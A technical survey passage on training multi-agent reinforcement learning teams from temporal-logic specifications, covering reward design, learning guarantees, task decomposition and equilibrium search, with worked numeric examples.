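The return is therefore at most 1 − γᴴ below the probability. To keep the difference within a chosen tolerance ξ, it is enough to set

γ ≥ (1 − ξ)^(1/H).

For 20 steps and a tolerance of 0.05, γ must be at least 0.9975. The policy that always succeeds then scores about 0.95 and the risky one about 0.90, so the ranking is correct again. For 256 steps, γ must be at least 0.9998.

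The bound also applies to teams and games. A team that maximises the discounted return has a satisfaction probability within ξ of the best possible. In a game, if no agent can gain more than ε in discounted return by deviating, none can gain more than ε + ξ in satisfaction probability. The bias disappears when γ = 1.

Another remedy is to discount only in some states. Hasanbeig and colleagues suggest a discount factor below 1 in states that give a reward and a factor of 1 everywhere else, so the agent loses nothing by taking longer to reach a reward. Almanac, Hammond and colleagues' algorithm for teams, also uses a state-dependent discount.

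### Runs that never end

A terminal reward is given when an episode ends, so it can't be used for a requirement about an infinite run. For such requirements, researchers use a Büchi automaton, which accepts runs that pass through accepting states infinitely often. Manganaris and colleagues' office robot has to keep visiting two offices forever, which is written as G F o₁ ∧ G F o₂. Its automaton advances after a visit to the first office, passes through an accepting state after a subsequent visit to the second, and then starts again. A generalised Büchi automaton has several sets of accepting states and requires the run to visit each set infinitely often.

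The formula F G p means that p eventually becomes true and then stays true forever. No deterministic Büchi automaton can recognise this, because p might still fail later, however long it has been true. A limit-deterministic automaton can, because its states are split into an initial part and an accepting part. At some point it jumps to the accepting part without reading a label, which amounts to a guess that p will hold from then on. If p fails after the jump, the automaton rejects the run.

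Hasanbeig and colleagues make the jump an extra action, so the learning agent decides when to take it. For formulas with no "until" inside an "always", they report that the automaton is at worst exponentially larger than the formula, whereas the older deterministic Rabin automata can be doubly exponentially larger. They also warn that some limit-deterministic automata give wrong satisfaction probabilities. When several agents share one automaton, the designer must also decide which agent controls the jump. LTLf avoids these difficulties because its automata are deterministic and need no jumps.

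The reward has to change as well. One option is to reward every visit to an accepting state, with a discount factor η at those visits and no discounting elsewhere, but this can rank a robot that violates the formula above one that often satisfies it. If each visit gives 1 − η before discounting, k visits add up to 1 − ηᵏ, and infinitely many add up to 1. At η = 0.99, a robot that makes 100 visits and then stops permanently receives 0.63, although its run violates the formula. A robot that patrols forever in 60 per cent of runs and never starts in the rest receives only 0.60 on average. Raising η to 0.999 cuts the first robot's reward to 0.095 and corrects the ranking, but for any fixed η, a large enough number of visits would cause the same error.

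The long-run average reward does not discount, but giving a reward of 1 for each visit to an accepting state still ranks patrols wrongly. A patrol that always succeeds but makes a visit only every 100 steps averages 0.01 per step. One that succeeds in only 60 per cent of runs, but makes a visit every second step in those runs, averages 0.3.

A newer translation solves this problem and preserves optimal policies for every LTL formula. Its reward machine records which transitions have occurred and uses them to identify sets of states in which the agent can remain forever while satisfying the formula. It gives a reward of 1 for each step the agent stays in such a set, so the reward no longer depends on how often the agent visits accepting states. The translation is harder to use with several agents because, as Adalat and colleagues point out, whether one agent can remain in such a set depends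 on what the others do.

### Why LTL has no general learning guarantee

Even with a correct reward, we still need to know how much training is enough. The usual standard is a probably approximately correct (PAC) guarantee. For a chosen error ε and failure probability δ, the algorithm must find a policy within ε of the best with probability at least 1 − δ. The number of samples it needs may depend on ε, δ and the numbers of states and actions, but not on the environment's transition probabilities, which are unknown.

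Yang and colleagues proved that a single agent can have such a guarantee for an LTL formula only if the formula is finitary, meaning that one can always tell whether it is true after a fixed number of steps. The formula "p is true now and at the next step" is finitary, while F p and G p are not.

Their proof uses a pair of environments that are hard to tell apart. The agent starts in a state g with two actions. One action leads to the goal with probability p and the other leads to a dead end with probability p, and otherwise the agent stays in g. The two environments differ only in which action is the good one. Until the agent has seen a transition out of g, it can only guess. For the formula "eventually reach the goal", the number of samples N must satisfy

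N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p).

For δ = 0.05, this means at least 22 samples if p = 0.1, 230 if p = 0.01 and about 2.3 million if p is one in a million. The agent doesn't know p, so no number of samples is enough for every environment. Yang and colleagues tested several existing algorithms and found that they needed more samples as p fell.

*A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (2021), by Alur and colleagues, proves a related result for safety properties. It also shows that converting LTL step by step into discounted rewards is not enough for a guarantee. Safety is difficult because a tiny change in the environment can change whether a safety property holds. Suppose a parked robot has either no chance of being hit or a one-in-a-million chance at each step. After 1,000 steps, the two cases almost always look identical. Over an infinite run, however, G ¬c (the robot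 is never hit) has probability 1 in the first case and 0 in the second.

Over 20 steps, the same two cases have satisfaction probabilities of 1 and 0.99998, which is why a time limit helps. An LTLf objective with at most H steps is finitary, so the impossibility result does not apply. However, Yang and colleagues' positive result covers one agent in a fixed environment, and when agents learn together, each agent's environment changes as the others learn.

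There are other ways around the theorem. Yang and colleagues cite algorithms that have a guarantee if the user knows the smallest transition probability in the environment, or how long it takes to reach a steady state. Other algorithms report whatever accuracy they have reached when time runs out, which may be none. Yang and colleagues also conjecture that discounted versions of LTL are learnable for a fixed discount. Researchers have continued to look for guarantees, as in *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-regular Objectives in MDPs* (2023), but under the theorem any such guarantee has to use some further assumption or measure of the environment's difficulty. Using average rewards doesn't avoid the problem, because they also have no general guarantee without assumptions about the environment.

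### Giving agents a more frequent signal

A terminal reward can leave untrained agents without a learning signal for a long time, as with the robots that all had to lift at once. If a task requires picking the one correct action out of three 20 times in a row, an agent acting at random succeeds about once in 3.5 billion attempts.

Reward shaping adds intermediate rewards for progress, but a poorly chosen bonus can lead agents to maximise the bonus instead of meeting the objective. Suppose the corridor robots get 0.2 for every step spent in the state "Only A", as well as 1 for final acceptance. If A crosses at step 5 and B at step 10, they earn 1 from the five bonus steps and 1 for acceptance, a total of 2. If B never crosses, they earn 3.2 from 16 bonus steps.

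A safer method is to give each automaton state m a potential Φ(m) and pay the change at every step:

bonus = γ Φ(m′) − Φ(m).

Suppose γ = 1 and Φ is 0 for "Neither crossed" and "Failed", ½ when one robot has crossed and 1 when both have. The robots receive ½ at the first crossing and lose it if they then collide. If both cross, they receive another ½, and when the episode ends the potential returns to 0, which cancels the final reward of 1. The agents get feedback earlier, but the equilibria do not change because every successful run still earns 1 in total and every failed run 0.

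SPECTRL includes shaping in the program that converts a specification into rewards. Doshi ranks automaton states by progress and gives a reward of 50 times the rank. States share a rank if the automaton can move back and forth between them. Doshi recommends basing the reward on a potential, and reports that shaping greatly reduced training time for two centrally controlled robots in a grid world. If the discount factor was too low, however, agents could learn to stay at their current rank because the reward for the next one was too far away.

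Shaping can also lead agents into a dead end. *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning* describes a nine-room building where a robot must visit either of two regions and then a third. The first region is behind an obstacle, while the second is easy to reach but has no direct path to the third. Algorithms that turned the specification into rewards learned to go to the easy region and got stuck there. A method that learned the parts of the route separately and then planned over the whole specification avoided this.

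The problem persists in recent single-agent work. *JAXOLOTL* (Jackermeier, Cloete and Abate, 2026) compared six methods for training one agent to follow many different LTL instructions. The methods that considered the whole formula performed worse as the number of labels grew. Those that handled many labels better planned only one subgoal at a time and relied on simplifications designed for the particular environment.

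Signal temporal logic gives each run a graded score, called robustness. For a label of the form x ≥ k, the score is x − k. "Not" reverses the sign, and "and" takes the smaller of two scores. "Eventually" takes the highest score over the run, and "always" takes the lowest. A positive score means the run satisfies the formula, and a negative score means it doesn't.

Suppose A must eventually travel at least 4 metres and always stay at least 0.5 metres from B. The scores for four runs are:

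| Run | Furthest distance | Smallest gap | "Eventually" score | "Always" score | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A stops early | 1.0 | 2.0 | −3.0 | 1.5 | −3.0 |
| A nearly crosses | 3.5 | 0.9 | −0.5 | 0.4 | −0.5 |
| A crosses but comes too close | 4.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| A crosses safely | 4.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Three of these runs fail, and a terminal reward would give them all 0. Robustness is higher for a run that nearly crosses than for one that stops early. But it is also higher for the run that breaks the safety rule than for the one in which A stops half a metre short, because 20 centimetres of missing clearance counts as a smaller failure than 50 centimetres of missing progress.

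Maximising average robustness can also select a policy that satisfies the formula less often. A policy with a robustness of 0.1 in every run always satisfies the formula and averages 0.1. A policy with a robustness of 0.6 in 80 per cent of runs and −0.4 in the rest averages 0.4, but it violates the formula in one run in five. Designers can use robustness to guide training, but they should judge the result by how often runs satisfy the formula.

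Counterfactual experience replay lets agents learn more from each run without changing the reward function. Adalat and colleagues take a recorded run, keep the observations and actions, and recompute the rewards as if the agent's automaton had started in a different state. Suppose B crosses while A stays in its bay for the whole run. The automaton ends in "Only B" and the reward is 0. If the program replays the same labels from "Only A", B's crossing moves the automaton to "Both" and the reward is 1, so B can learn from the same run that crossing is rewarded once A has been across.

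Replaying a run with a substituted automaton state is legitimate for one agent because the automaton has no effect on how the robots move. PPO needs a correction because its updates are designed for actions that the agent chose in the situation being replayed. If the agent chose an action with probability 0.5 in the real run but would choose it with probability 0.1 from the substituted state, Adalat and colleagues' correction gives the action a weight of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2.

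With several agents, their method relabels each agent's automaton separately and leaves the other agents' actions unchanged. That can mislead an agent whose partners respond to progress on the formula. B may have waited in the real run because A had not crossed. A replay that starts from "Only A" then shows B waiting, although B would go in that state.

Adalat and colleagues found that versions with replay had the highest satisfaction probability on five of eight tasks. But they picked the best combination of learner and agent for each task, so this is only modest evidence that replay helps in general.

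## Training a team on shared specifications

Agents with a common goal can learn the whole task jointly, or the designer can first divide it into parts for them to learn separately. Joint learning doesn't rule out any way of cooperating, but it has the usual problems of a shared reward: each agent's environment changes as the others learn, idle agents get credit, and the team can settle on a poor joint policy. Dividing the task gives each agent its own reward, but the designer has to find a division that suits both the formula and the environment.

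### Extended Markov games

León and Belardinelli (2020), in *Extended Markov Games to Learn Multiple Tasks in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a general model in which several agents learn several specifications at the same time. The specifications are in co-safe LTL, which has no "always" and allows "not" only in front of a label, so a finite stretch of the run is enough to confirm any true formula. In their running example, agents in a grid world make shears from wood and iron at a workbench:

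F (wood ∧ F workbench) ∧ F (iron ∧ F workbench)

The agents need to use the workbench only once if they have already collected both materials. As they make progress, a program rewrites the formula so that only the unfinished part remains. Once they have the wood, for example, the first half becomes F workbench. Every agent receives the same reward when the team completes the specification.

Hammond and colleagues object that this approach combines all the objectives into one reward machine and trains the agents with independent Q-learning, which often fails to converge or gives poor results. Their objection about convergence is weaker for a team than for opponents, because a shared reward makes the task a potential game, though such a game can still have poor equilibria. Co-safe LTL also can't express an endless patrol.

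### Almanac's objective

Hammond and colleagues' own algorithm, Almanac, handles full LTL and any number of specifications. For specifications φⱼ with weights wⱼ, it looks for a joint policy that maximises

Σ wⱼ Pr(φⱼ),

where Pr(φⱼ) is the satisfaction probability of φⱼ. All the agents share this objective, even if the designer wrote each formula with a particular agent in mind.

Maximizing a weighted sum can favor one specification at the expense of another. Suppose two specifications have equal weights that sum to 1. One joint policy satisfies them with probabilities 1.0 and 0.3, and another satisfies each with probability 0.6. Under Almanac's objective, the lopsided policy scores higher, at 0.65 against 0.60. The designer can reverse this by giving the first specification a weight below 0.43. But if a third policy satisfies them with probabilities 0.3 and 1.0, no weights give the balanced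 policy the highest score, because one of the other two always scores at least 0.65.

Weighting formulas also differs from joining them with "and". Suppose one joint policy satisfies both formulas in 60 per cent of runs and neither in the rest, while another satisfies each formula in 70 per cent of runs but both together in only 40 per cent. The weighted sum is higher for the second policy, although it satisfies both formulas less often. Hammond and colleagues point out this difference and argue only that weights let designers express more goals. In the corridor, where both robots need to cross, a designer should join the formulas with "and".

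### Rewards, patience and haste

Almanac's agents learn in the product game. They receive a reward of 1 for each visit to an accepting state, and a discount factor η applies only at those visits. A run that visits accepting states infinitely often therefore has a return of 1/(1 − η).

As the patrol robots showed, a low η can rank a run that eventually fails above a policy that often succeeds. Hammond and colleagues prove that some η below 1 is high enough to prevent this. If the best joint policy has a weighted satisfaction probability of p* and a worse one has p, it is enough that

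η > [(1 − p*)/(1 − p)]^(1/f),

where f is the largest number of visits in a run that eventually stops making them. For the patrol robots, p* = 0.6, p = 0 and f = 100, so the threshold is about 0.991. That is why 0.99 gave the wrong ranking and 0.999 the right one. Designers can't calculate the threshold beforehand, because it depends on probabilities that the agents have yet to discover.

Hammond and colleagues use a small example to show how the lack of discounting between rewards causes a problem for ordinary Q-learning. An agent can stay where it is, or try an action that reaches the goal one time in ten and otherwise leads to a dead end. With η = 0.9 the goal has a value of 10, so trying the action has an expected value of 1. Staying also has a value of 1, because the agent can still try later and the delay is not discounted.

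Suppose the agent is lucky at first and its estimate for trying rises to 1.45. If it then stays put for five steps, its estimate for staying rises to 1.036. That estimate can never fall, because each update moves it towards the best estimate in the same state, which is at least as high. Once further failures bring the estimate for trying back to 1, the agent prefers to stay forever.

Almanac avoids this by waiting. It keeps a list of the states visited since the last reward and updates them only when a reward arrives, or when the agents reach a state with an estimated value of zero. After a reward in state s′, each state s on the list gets the update

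V(s) ← (1 − α) V(s) + α [1 + η V(s′)].

Every update that relies on another estimate now discounts it, so errors shrink instead of sustaining themselves.

Like the formulas, the resulting "patient" critic, or value estimate, does not distinguish between fast and slow policies. Almanac therefore learns a second, "hasty" critic with an ordinary discount at every step. It uses this critic only to choose among policies to which the patient critic assigns equal value, so it does not accept a lower satisfaction probability in exchange for speed.

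### How the agents change their policies

Each agent updates its policy with a natural gradient. An ordinary gradient can be tiny just because of how the policy turns its parameters into probabilities. Suppose an agent takes an action with probability 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), currently 1 per cent, and the action is better than the alternative by Δ. The ordinary gradient with respect to θ is 0.01 × 0.99 × Δ, or about 0.0099Δ. The natural gradient divides this by the Fisher information, which measures how strongly θ affects the probabilities. The Fisher information here is 0.0099, so the natural gradient is Δ and the agent learns about a hundred times faster with the same step size.

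With several agents, agent i looks for a vector xᵢ such that

xᵢ · ∇ log πᵢ(aᵢ | s) ≈ A(s, a),

where A(s, a) is how much better the joint action a is than the team's average behaviour in state s. The agent is trying to predict the team's advantage from its own action alone. If its action makes no difference, the best fit is zero, so an idle agent gets no false encouragement. But the prediction still averages over what the partners do, which is how relative overgeneralisation arises.

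Almanac also addresses part of the non-stationarity. The critics learn fastest, the gradients more slowly, and the policies change only once the gradients have converged, so the critics estimate values for a fixed joint policy. Each agent's policy still changes after each round, and the direction of the change depends on its partners' current policies.

### What the theorem guarantees

Hammond and colleagues prove that, as training continues indefinitely, Almanac converges to the neighbourhood of an optimum. The kind of optimum depends on how the agents store their policies.

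If each agent has its own parameters, the result is a local optimum, which here means a Nash equilibrium. This equilibrium may be as poor as the coin-tossing one in the corridor.

If every agent stores parameters for the whole joint policy, the result is a global optimum. The agents share a random seed, so they all draw the same joint action at each step, and each carries out its own part. In effect, a single controller chooses for the team, and the agents don't need to send messages during the run. But every agent has to observe the full state, and the joint policy has to cover every joint action.

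The size of the neighbourhood depends on how well each agent can fit the advantage. For one specification, the bound on the loss in value is

√e × M / [(1 − η) P],

where e is the fitting error, M is the longest expected wait between rewards and P is the probability that the optimal policy keeps earning rewards forever. The largest possible value is 1/(1 − η), so with √e = 0.01, M = 10 and P = 1 the loss could be 10 per cent of the maximum. A policy stored as a table, or a sufficiently large neural network, can bring e to zero.

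The theorem has several other conditions, including finitely many states and actions, smooth policies that start by choosing uniformly at random, and suitable step sizes. It also requires the product game to be irreducible, meaning that the agents can eventually get from every state to every other under any policy they might use. This requirement is hard to reconcile with the purpose of the algorithm, because any specification that can be permanently violated breaks it. In the corridor automaton, for example, nothing leads out of "Failed". Even F a breaks the condition, because its automaton never leaves the state that records a crossing.

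Taken literally, the condition means that every joint policy already satisfies the specification, which leaves almost nothing to learn. In a finite irreducible game, a run visits every state infinitely often with probability 1, including the accepting states.

Hammond and colleagues list irreducibility as a standard assumption for actor-critic methods. But their proof deals with runs that stop earning rewards, and their Q-learning example contains a dead end, so they probably intended something weaker. Almanac restarts its training episodes at random, and if restarts counted as moves, the agents could return from "Failed" to the start. The theorem would need a proof under that weaker condition before anyone could rely on it for "never collide".

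### The test against exact answers

To test Almanac, Hammond and colleagues used PRISM, a model checker that calculates satisfaction probabilities from a complete model of the game. The games had 2 to 1,024 states, one to five agents, and one or two specifications. For each setting, they generated ten random games, trained for 5,000 episodes, and compared the weighted satisfaction probability of the learned policies with the best possible.

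PRISM was limited to 16 gigabytes of memory and twelve hours, and it finished in 75 of the 100 settings. The errors in the table are averaged over all the game sizes for which PRISM produced an answer, and they range from 0.01 to 0.54.

| Agents | Average error, one specification | Average error, two specifications |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| 4 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
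| 5 | 0.18 | 0.24 |

Errors do not clearly grow with the number of agents, but PRISM failed more often on larger games, so the rows cover different game sizes. The mean error over all 75 settings is 0.21, enough to reduce an achievable satisfaction probability of 0.9 to about 0.7. The largest error, 0.54, came from games with only two agents and two states. The theorem describes unlimited training, so these results don't contradict it, but they show that 5,000 episodes can leave a team far from the optimum even in tiny games. The experiment included no other learning algorithm, so it does not show whether Almanac improves on independent learners.

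### Dividing a reward machine among agents

In *Reward Machines for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Neary and colleagues (2020) divide one reward machine for the whole team into one for each agent. The team's machine moves between states when events occur. The designer gives each agent a local event set, containing the events that matter to that agent. A program then projects the team's machine onto each set by merging states separated only by events outside that set.

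Suppose robot A has to fetch a key (event k) and unlock a door (event d), after which robot B goes through and starts a generator (event g). A's local events are k and d, and B's are d and g. Their machines progress as follows:

| Team's progress | A's machine | B's machine |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing done | Waiting for k | Waiting for d |
| Key fetched | Waiting for d | Waiting for d |
| Door unlocked | Finished | Waiting for g |
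| Generator started | Finished | Finished |

B's machine has three states instead of four because it does not need to track whether A has the key yet. Unlocking the door is a shared event, so it has to advance both machines at once or neither.

Local success implies team success only if the division is valid. A division is valid when the agents' machines, run side by side, are bisimilar to the team's machine, meaning that each system can match every move of the other. *Learning Symbolic Task Decompositions for Multi-Agent Teams* (Shah, Lauffer and colleagues, 2025) explains that a sequence of events then completes the team's task if and only if it completes every agent's sub-task. The division above is valid. But if the designer left d out of B's set, B's machine would finish whenever g happened. The sequence g, k, d would then complete both sub-tasks but not the team's task, which requires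 the generator to start after the door is unlocked.

A valid division guarantees that the team succeeds when every agent does, which is less likely than any one agent succeeding. If agent i completes its sub-task with probability pᵢ when all n agents act together, the team's probability p satisfies

max(0, Σ pᵢ − (n − 1)) ≤ p ≤ min pᵢ.

Ten agents that each succeed 95 per cent of the time could therefore fail as a team in half of all runs.

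Dividing the team's task makes credit assignment much easier, because each agent earns its reward by completing its own sub-task. It can also remove non-stationarity from training, since each agent can practise alone. The trainer then has to simulate events that absent partners would cause. In *Decentralizing Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Causal Information* (2025), an event under another agent's control occurs with a fixed probability at each step. Suppose agent A must unlock a door for agent B. If the simulated door unlocks with probability 0.1 per step, B waits ten steps on average in training, and it may be badly prepared if the real A usually takes fifty.

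According to Shah and colleagues, valid divisions designed by hand helped agents learn faster in environments small enough for values to be stored in a table. They add that this work assumed the agents' movements do not affect one another. That assumption fails in the corridor. If A trains alone on F a ∧ G ¬c and B trains alone on F b ∧ G ¬c, each learns to drive straight in, and they collide at the third step when put together.

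Designers do not have to draw the team's machine by hand. They can synthesise it from alternating-time temporal logic, which describes what a group of agents can bring about. If d now means that both robots are across the corridor, the formula

⟨⟨A, B⟩⟩ (¬c U d)

is true when A and B have a joint strategy that guarantees d with no collision beforehand. A model checker can search a simplified model of the environment for such a strategy, and a program can convert the strategy into a reward machine to divide among the agents. If no strategy exists in the model, the designer finds out before training. The price is that somebody has to supply the model, and a strategy that works in it may fail in the real environment.

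DistSPECTRL, a multi-agent extension of SPECTRL, separates local and global objectives in its specification language. Agents pursue local objectives without coordinating and communicate only for the global ones.

### Learning which division works

A team can often divide a task in many valid ways, and the best one depends on the environment. In an example from Shah and colleagues, two of three robots must first meet at a headquarters, and then the team must visit a red and a yellow station. Only one robot at a time may be in a hazardous region, but the robots do not know where that region is. A designer cannot work out from the formula alone which robot should go where.

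LOTaD learns the division and the policies together. It generates the ten highest-scoring valid divisions, favouring small event sets of similar size, and selects one at the start of each training episode. All the agents use copies of a single neural network that receives the chosen division as an input. A robot that learns to reach the headquarters under one division can reuse the skill under another.

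To choose a division, LOTaD keeps a running estimate of how well each agent does on each sub-task:

V = Σ α^(H − h) r_h

Here r_h is the agent's reward in episode h, H is the latest episode, and α is a decay rate that gives recent episodes more weight. LOTaD averages the agents' estimates and adds a bonus for divisions it has rarely tried, a rule known as upper confidence bounds.

Averaging sub-task success rates can hide one agent's failure. Rates of 1, 1 and 0 average 0.67, but the team never finishes. A team whose three agents each have a rate of 0.6 has a lower average but may finish in up to 60 per cent of runs.

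LOTaD trains the agents together so they can learn to deal with one another. It also shows each agent the team's progress on the overall task and gives a small reward when the team completes it. Without these additions, a robot that has reached the yellow station inside the hazardous region has no reason to leave, and its partner can't get to the red station. When Shah and colleagues removed the information about the overall task, the team largely failed in this environment. Removing it made no significant difference in environments where the agents did not get in each other's way.

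The experiments compared LOTaD with two baselines in five environments, including two kitchens from the game Overcooked, using five random seeds. One baseline chose a division of the task before training, and the other gave every agent the whole task. LOTaD earned the highest discounted reward in all five environments, while agents given the whole task consistently did worst. The comparison somewhat favours LOTaD, because its curves show the best of its ten divisions at each point in training. In a separate test, having too few or too many candidate divisions made learning harder.

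### Teams that can follow new specifications

The methods described so far train a team for a particular specification, so a new specification requires more training. Automata-conditioned policies avoid this by taking the specification as an input. In *Automata-Conditioned Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, a neural network first learns to summarise automata, which represent the tasks, as lists of numbers. Each agent then learns a policy that receives the state and the summaries of all the agents' tasks. The method covers finite tasks for individual agents, but not formulas about how the agents must coordinate.

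Guo, Işık and colleagues (2026), in *SpecMAGIC*, add coordination requirements and leave them to a planner. Each agent has its own LTL formula, and four operators connect the agents:

- α Req β: β must happen, and α must not happen before it. In LTL this is (¬α) U β.
- α EachReq β: β must happen before every separate occurrence of α.
- Sync[I, α, m]: at some step, at least m agents in the group I satisfy α simultaneously.
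- Async[I, α, m]: at least m agents in I satisfy α at some time, not necessarily together.

These operators shorten formulas that would be tedious to write in ordinary LTL. Without Sync, a designer who wants any five of ten robots to meet in one place has to list all 252 possible groups. The designer can also negate Sync. If h means "this robot is in the corridor", ¬Sync[{A, B}, h, 2] forbids robots A and B from being there at the same time.

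The planner first breaks each formula into possible sequences of reach-avoid subtasks, in which an agent must reach one thing while avoiding another. In one of Guo and colleagues' examples, agent 1 must reach a magenta region while avoiding blue, and agent 2 must reach blue while avoiding yellow. Agent 2 must reach blue before agent 1 reaches magenta, and both must be in a green region at the same time. One suitable plan sends agent 2 to blue, then agent 1 to magenta, then both to green.

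The planner finds such a plan by growing a search tree. It picks a random point in the tree, advances a random selection of the formulas by one subtask each, and combines what those subtasks require the agents to reach. It discards the step if any formula, including those that did not advance, requires the agents to avoid that combination. Sending agent 1 to magenta first fails this check. The search ends when every formula has reached the end of a sequence.

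Guo and colleagues prove that any plan the search returns satisfies the whole specification, and that if a suitable plan exists, the probability of finding one approaches 1 as the search continues. These guarantees don't cover how the agents carry out the plan, so an agent may still collide with another on its way to green, or fail to get there.

The agents learn to carry out subtasks without the planner. During training, each one receives a random subtask, is rewarded for completing it, and is penalised for collisions and for entering regions it should avoid. They learn with a form of independent PPO in a shared environment, so non-stationarity remains, but each agent's reward reflects its own subtask. A team reward would be confusing, because the same two subtasks might need to be simultaneous under one specification and independent under another. After training, the planner decides when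 each agent moves on to its next subtask.

Guo and colleagues tested three agents in a simulated area with randomly placed coloured regions, using five seeds and 100 runs per seed. The shorter specifications came from the range used to train the automata-conditioned policies, and the longer ones were outside it.

| Method and specifications | Success, shorter | Violation, shorter | Success, longer | Violation, longer |
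|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automata-conditioned, individual tasks | 0.21 | 0.66 | 0.04 | 0.74 |
| SpecMAGIC, individual tasks | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.96 | 0.04 |
| SpecMAGIC, with dependencies | 0.94 | 0.05 | 0.84 | 0.10 |
| SpecMAGIC, with counts | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| SpecMAGIC, with both | 0.91 | 0.07 | 0.83 | 0.08 |

The gap on individual tasks is large, but the test did not suit the automata-conditioned method, which assumes access to the agents' states. The agents here had only partial observations from simulated laser sensors. The figures also come from SpecMAGIC's own developers. They are better evidence that SpecMAGIC can handle unfamiliar specifications than that automata-conditioned policies cannot.

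The planner can handle more agents because it never builds an automaton for the whole specification. That automaton averaged about 99 states for three agents and 1,789 for five, and would have had more than 118,000 for ten. The search tree grew only from about 8 points to 13, although planning for ten agents took several hundred times as long as for three. A planner that built the combined automaton had similar success rates with three agents, but found no plan within ten minutes for four or more.

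The agents' own skills were harder to scale. Success fell when the team was larger than in training, because the area became more crowded. Guo and colleagues also acknowledge that the central planner may become a bottleneck in still larger teams.

### The parcel that two robots must lift

The parcel task shows how far these methods protect a team from a poor joint policy. Independent learners settle on dragging the parcel, which satisfies the specification with probability 0.7, although lifting it together always succeeds.

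Almanac's agents also end up dragging if they have separate policies, because the theorem requires them to start by choosing actions at random, which makes lifting look worst. This result is a local optimum in the theorem's sense. With a shared joint policy, Almanac compares all nine pairs of actions directly and can find that lifting together is best.

Dividing the task helps only if the specification includes lifting. If the team's reward machine contains the single event "the parcel arrives", both robots need that event, so the projection leaves each with the original machine. If the machine also contains "robot 1 lifts" and "robot 2 lifts", each robot can earn its reward by lifting, whatever its partner does. SpecMAGIC's planner would likewise send both robots to lift if the formula included Sync[{1, 2}, lift, 2]. In both cases the designer must know beforehand that lifting together is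 the right solution, whereas Almanac's shared policy can learn it.

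## Training agents whose specifications conflict

Almanac maximises a weighted sum of satisfaction probabilities, which suits agents that share that sum as their objective. If each agent has its own specification, the joint policy with the highest sum may require one agent to give way when it could do better by refusing.

Suppose two robots meet at a narrow gate, and each has to deliver a parcel before a deadline. These are their satisfaction probabilities, with A's first:

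| | B goes on | B gives way |
|---|---|---|
| A goes on | 0.6, 0.6 | 1, 0.5 |
| A gives way | 0.5, 1 | 0.7, 0.7 |

The total is highest, at 1.5, when one robot gives way and the other goes on. But the robot that gives way could raise its probability from 0.5 to 0.6 by going on too, which would cut the other's from 1 to 0.6. The only Nash equilibrium is for both to go on, with a total of 1.2.

### Approximate equilibrium

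Learning algorithms estimate probabilities from a limited number of runs, so researchers usually aim for an approximate equilibrium. Let pᵢ(π) be the probability that a run under the joint policy π satisfies agent i's specification. Then π is an ε-Nash equilibrium if, for every agent i and every alternative policy π′,

pᵢ(π′, π₋ᵢ) ≤ pᵢ(π) + ε.

In other words, its exploitability is at most ε. The result can depend on ε. At the gate, giving way to a robot that goes on is stable for ε = 0.1 but not for ε = 0.05.

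An equilibrium can leave some or even all specifications unmet. Suppose each of the corridor robots has to cross before the other, without a collision. If both drive in at once, they collide and both fail. Neither gains by waiting, because the other robot then crosses first. Driving in together is therefore an equilibrium with satisfaction probability 0 for both. Another equilibrium is for A to go and B to wait, in which case A succeeds.

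The designer therefore needs a way to choose among equilibria. Jothimurugan and colleagues look for an ε-Nash equilibrium with high social welfare, which is the average satisfaction probability of the n agents:

welfare(π) = (1/n) Σ pᵢ(π).

The two corridor equilibria have welfare 0 and 0.5.

### Candidates for the four-car intersection

The main example is an intersection with four cars. The blue car drives ahead of green and orange in the same lane, and black arrives from the side. Black has to cross before green and orange, while green and orange each have to cross before black. Blue has to cross before black and stay a car length ahead of the two cars behind it. No car may crash.

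The HighNashSearch algorithm starts by training candidate joint policies. For every possible group of cars, it looks for ways to satisfy all the members' specifications, ignoring those of the other cars. Each SPECTRL specification has a graph of intermediate goals, and the algorithm combines the graphs of the group's members. A node in the combined graph records how far each member has progressed, and every edge advances at least one of them.

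Black's and blue's graphs have one edge each, and their combined graph has three routes from start to finish: blue advances first, black advances first, or a single edge covers both crossings. The route where black advances first can't succeed, because blue's goal requires blue to be across while black is not.

Longer tasks have far more routes than edges. If two agents each have five goals in a fixed order, the combined graph has 85 edges and 1,683 routes. HighNashSearch therefore trains one policy per edge and chains the policies. For each edge, it uses Q-learning, treating all the agents as a single agent, to learn the joint actions most likely to complete that edge. It trains the policies in edge order, so that each one starts from states in which the earlier policies leave the agents.

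The algorithm then simulates each chain, estimates its social welfare and sorts the candidates from highest to lowest. The number of candidates depends on the agents and their specifications, but not on the number of states in the environment.

### A game against each deviating agent

The candidates come from cooperative training, so an agent may gain by abandoning them. HighNashSearch tests each agent j with a zero-sum game in which j maximises its own satisfaction probability and all the others together minimise it. The others must follow the candidate until j takes an action that the candidate does not prescribe. If dⱼ is agent j's satisfaction probability when both sides play optimally, the algorithm accepts the candidate only if, for every agent,

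dⱼ ≤ pⱼ(π) + ε − δ,

where δ allows for estimation error. With the experimental settings of ε = 0.06 and δ = 0.01, no agent's estimated gain may exceed 0.05.

The most promising candidate at the intersection satisfies three of the four specifications, for a welfare of up to 0.75. It requires black to stand still while the others cross. But blue stays a car length ahead of green and orange, which leaves a gap behind it. If black is waiting at the edge of the intersection when the gap arrives, its first departure from the plan takes it into the intersection before the others can block it. This raises black's satisfaction probability from 0 to far above the tolerance, so HighNashSearch rejects the candidate.

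The algorithm eventually accepts a candidate in which blue and black achieve their goals, for a welfare of about 0.5. Blue crosses first and black follows it through the gap. Green and orange fail, but neither can do better by changing only its own strategy. If green drives up early to get across before black, blue can stop in front of it, or black can enter the intersection first.

HighNashSearch returns a policy that includes these responses as punishment strategies. Every agent follows the candidate as long as all the others do. If one agent deviates first, the others switch to their strategies for punishing it. Jothimurugan and colleagues prove that if any set of punishments makes a candidate stable, the set that holds each deviator to the lowest probability of satisfying its specification does too, so solving one zero-sum game per agent is enough. Adding the punishments does not change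 the satisfaction probabilities, because the agents never use them if everyone follows the candidate.

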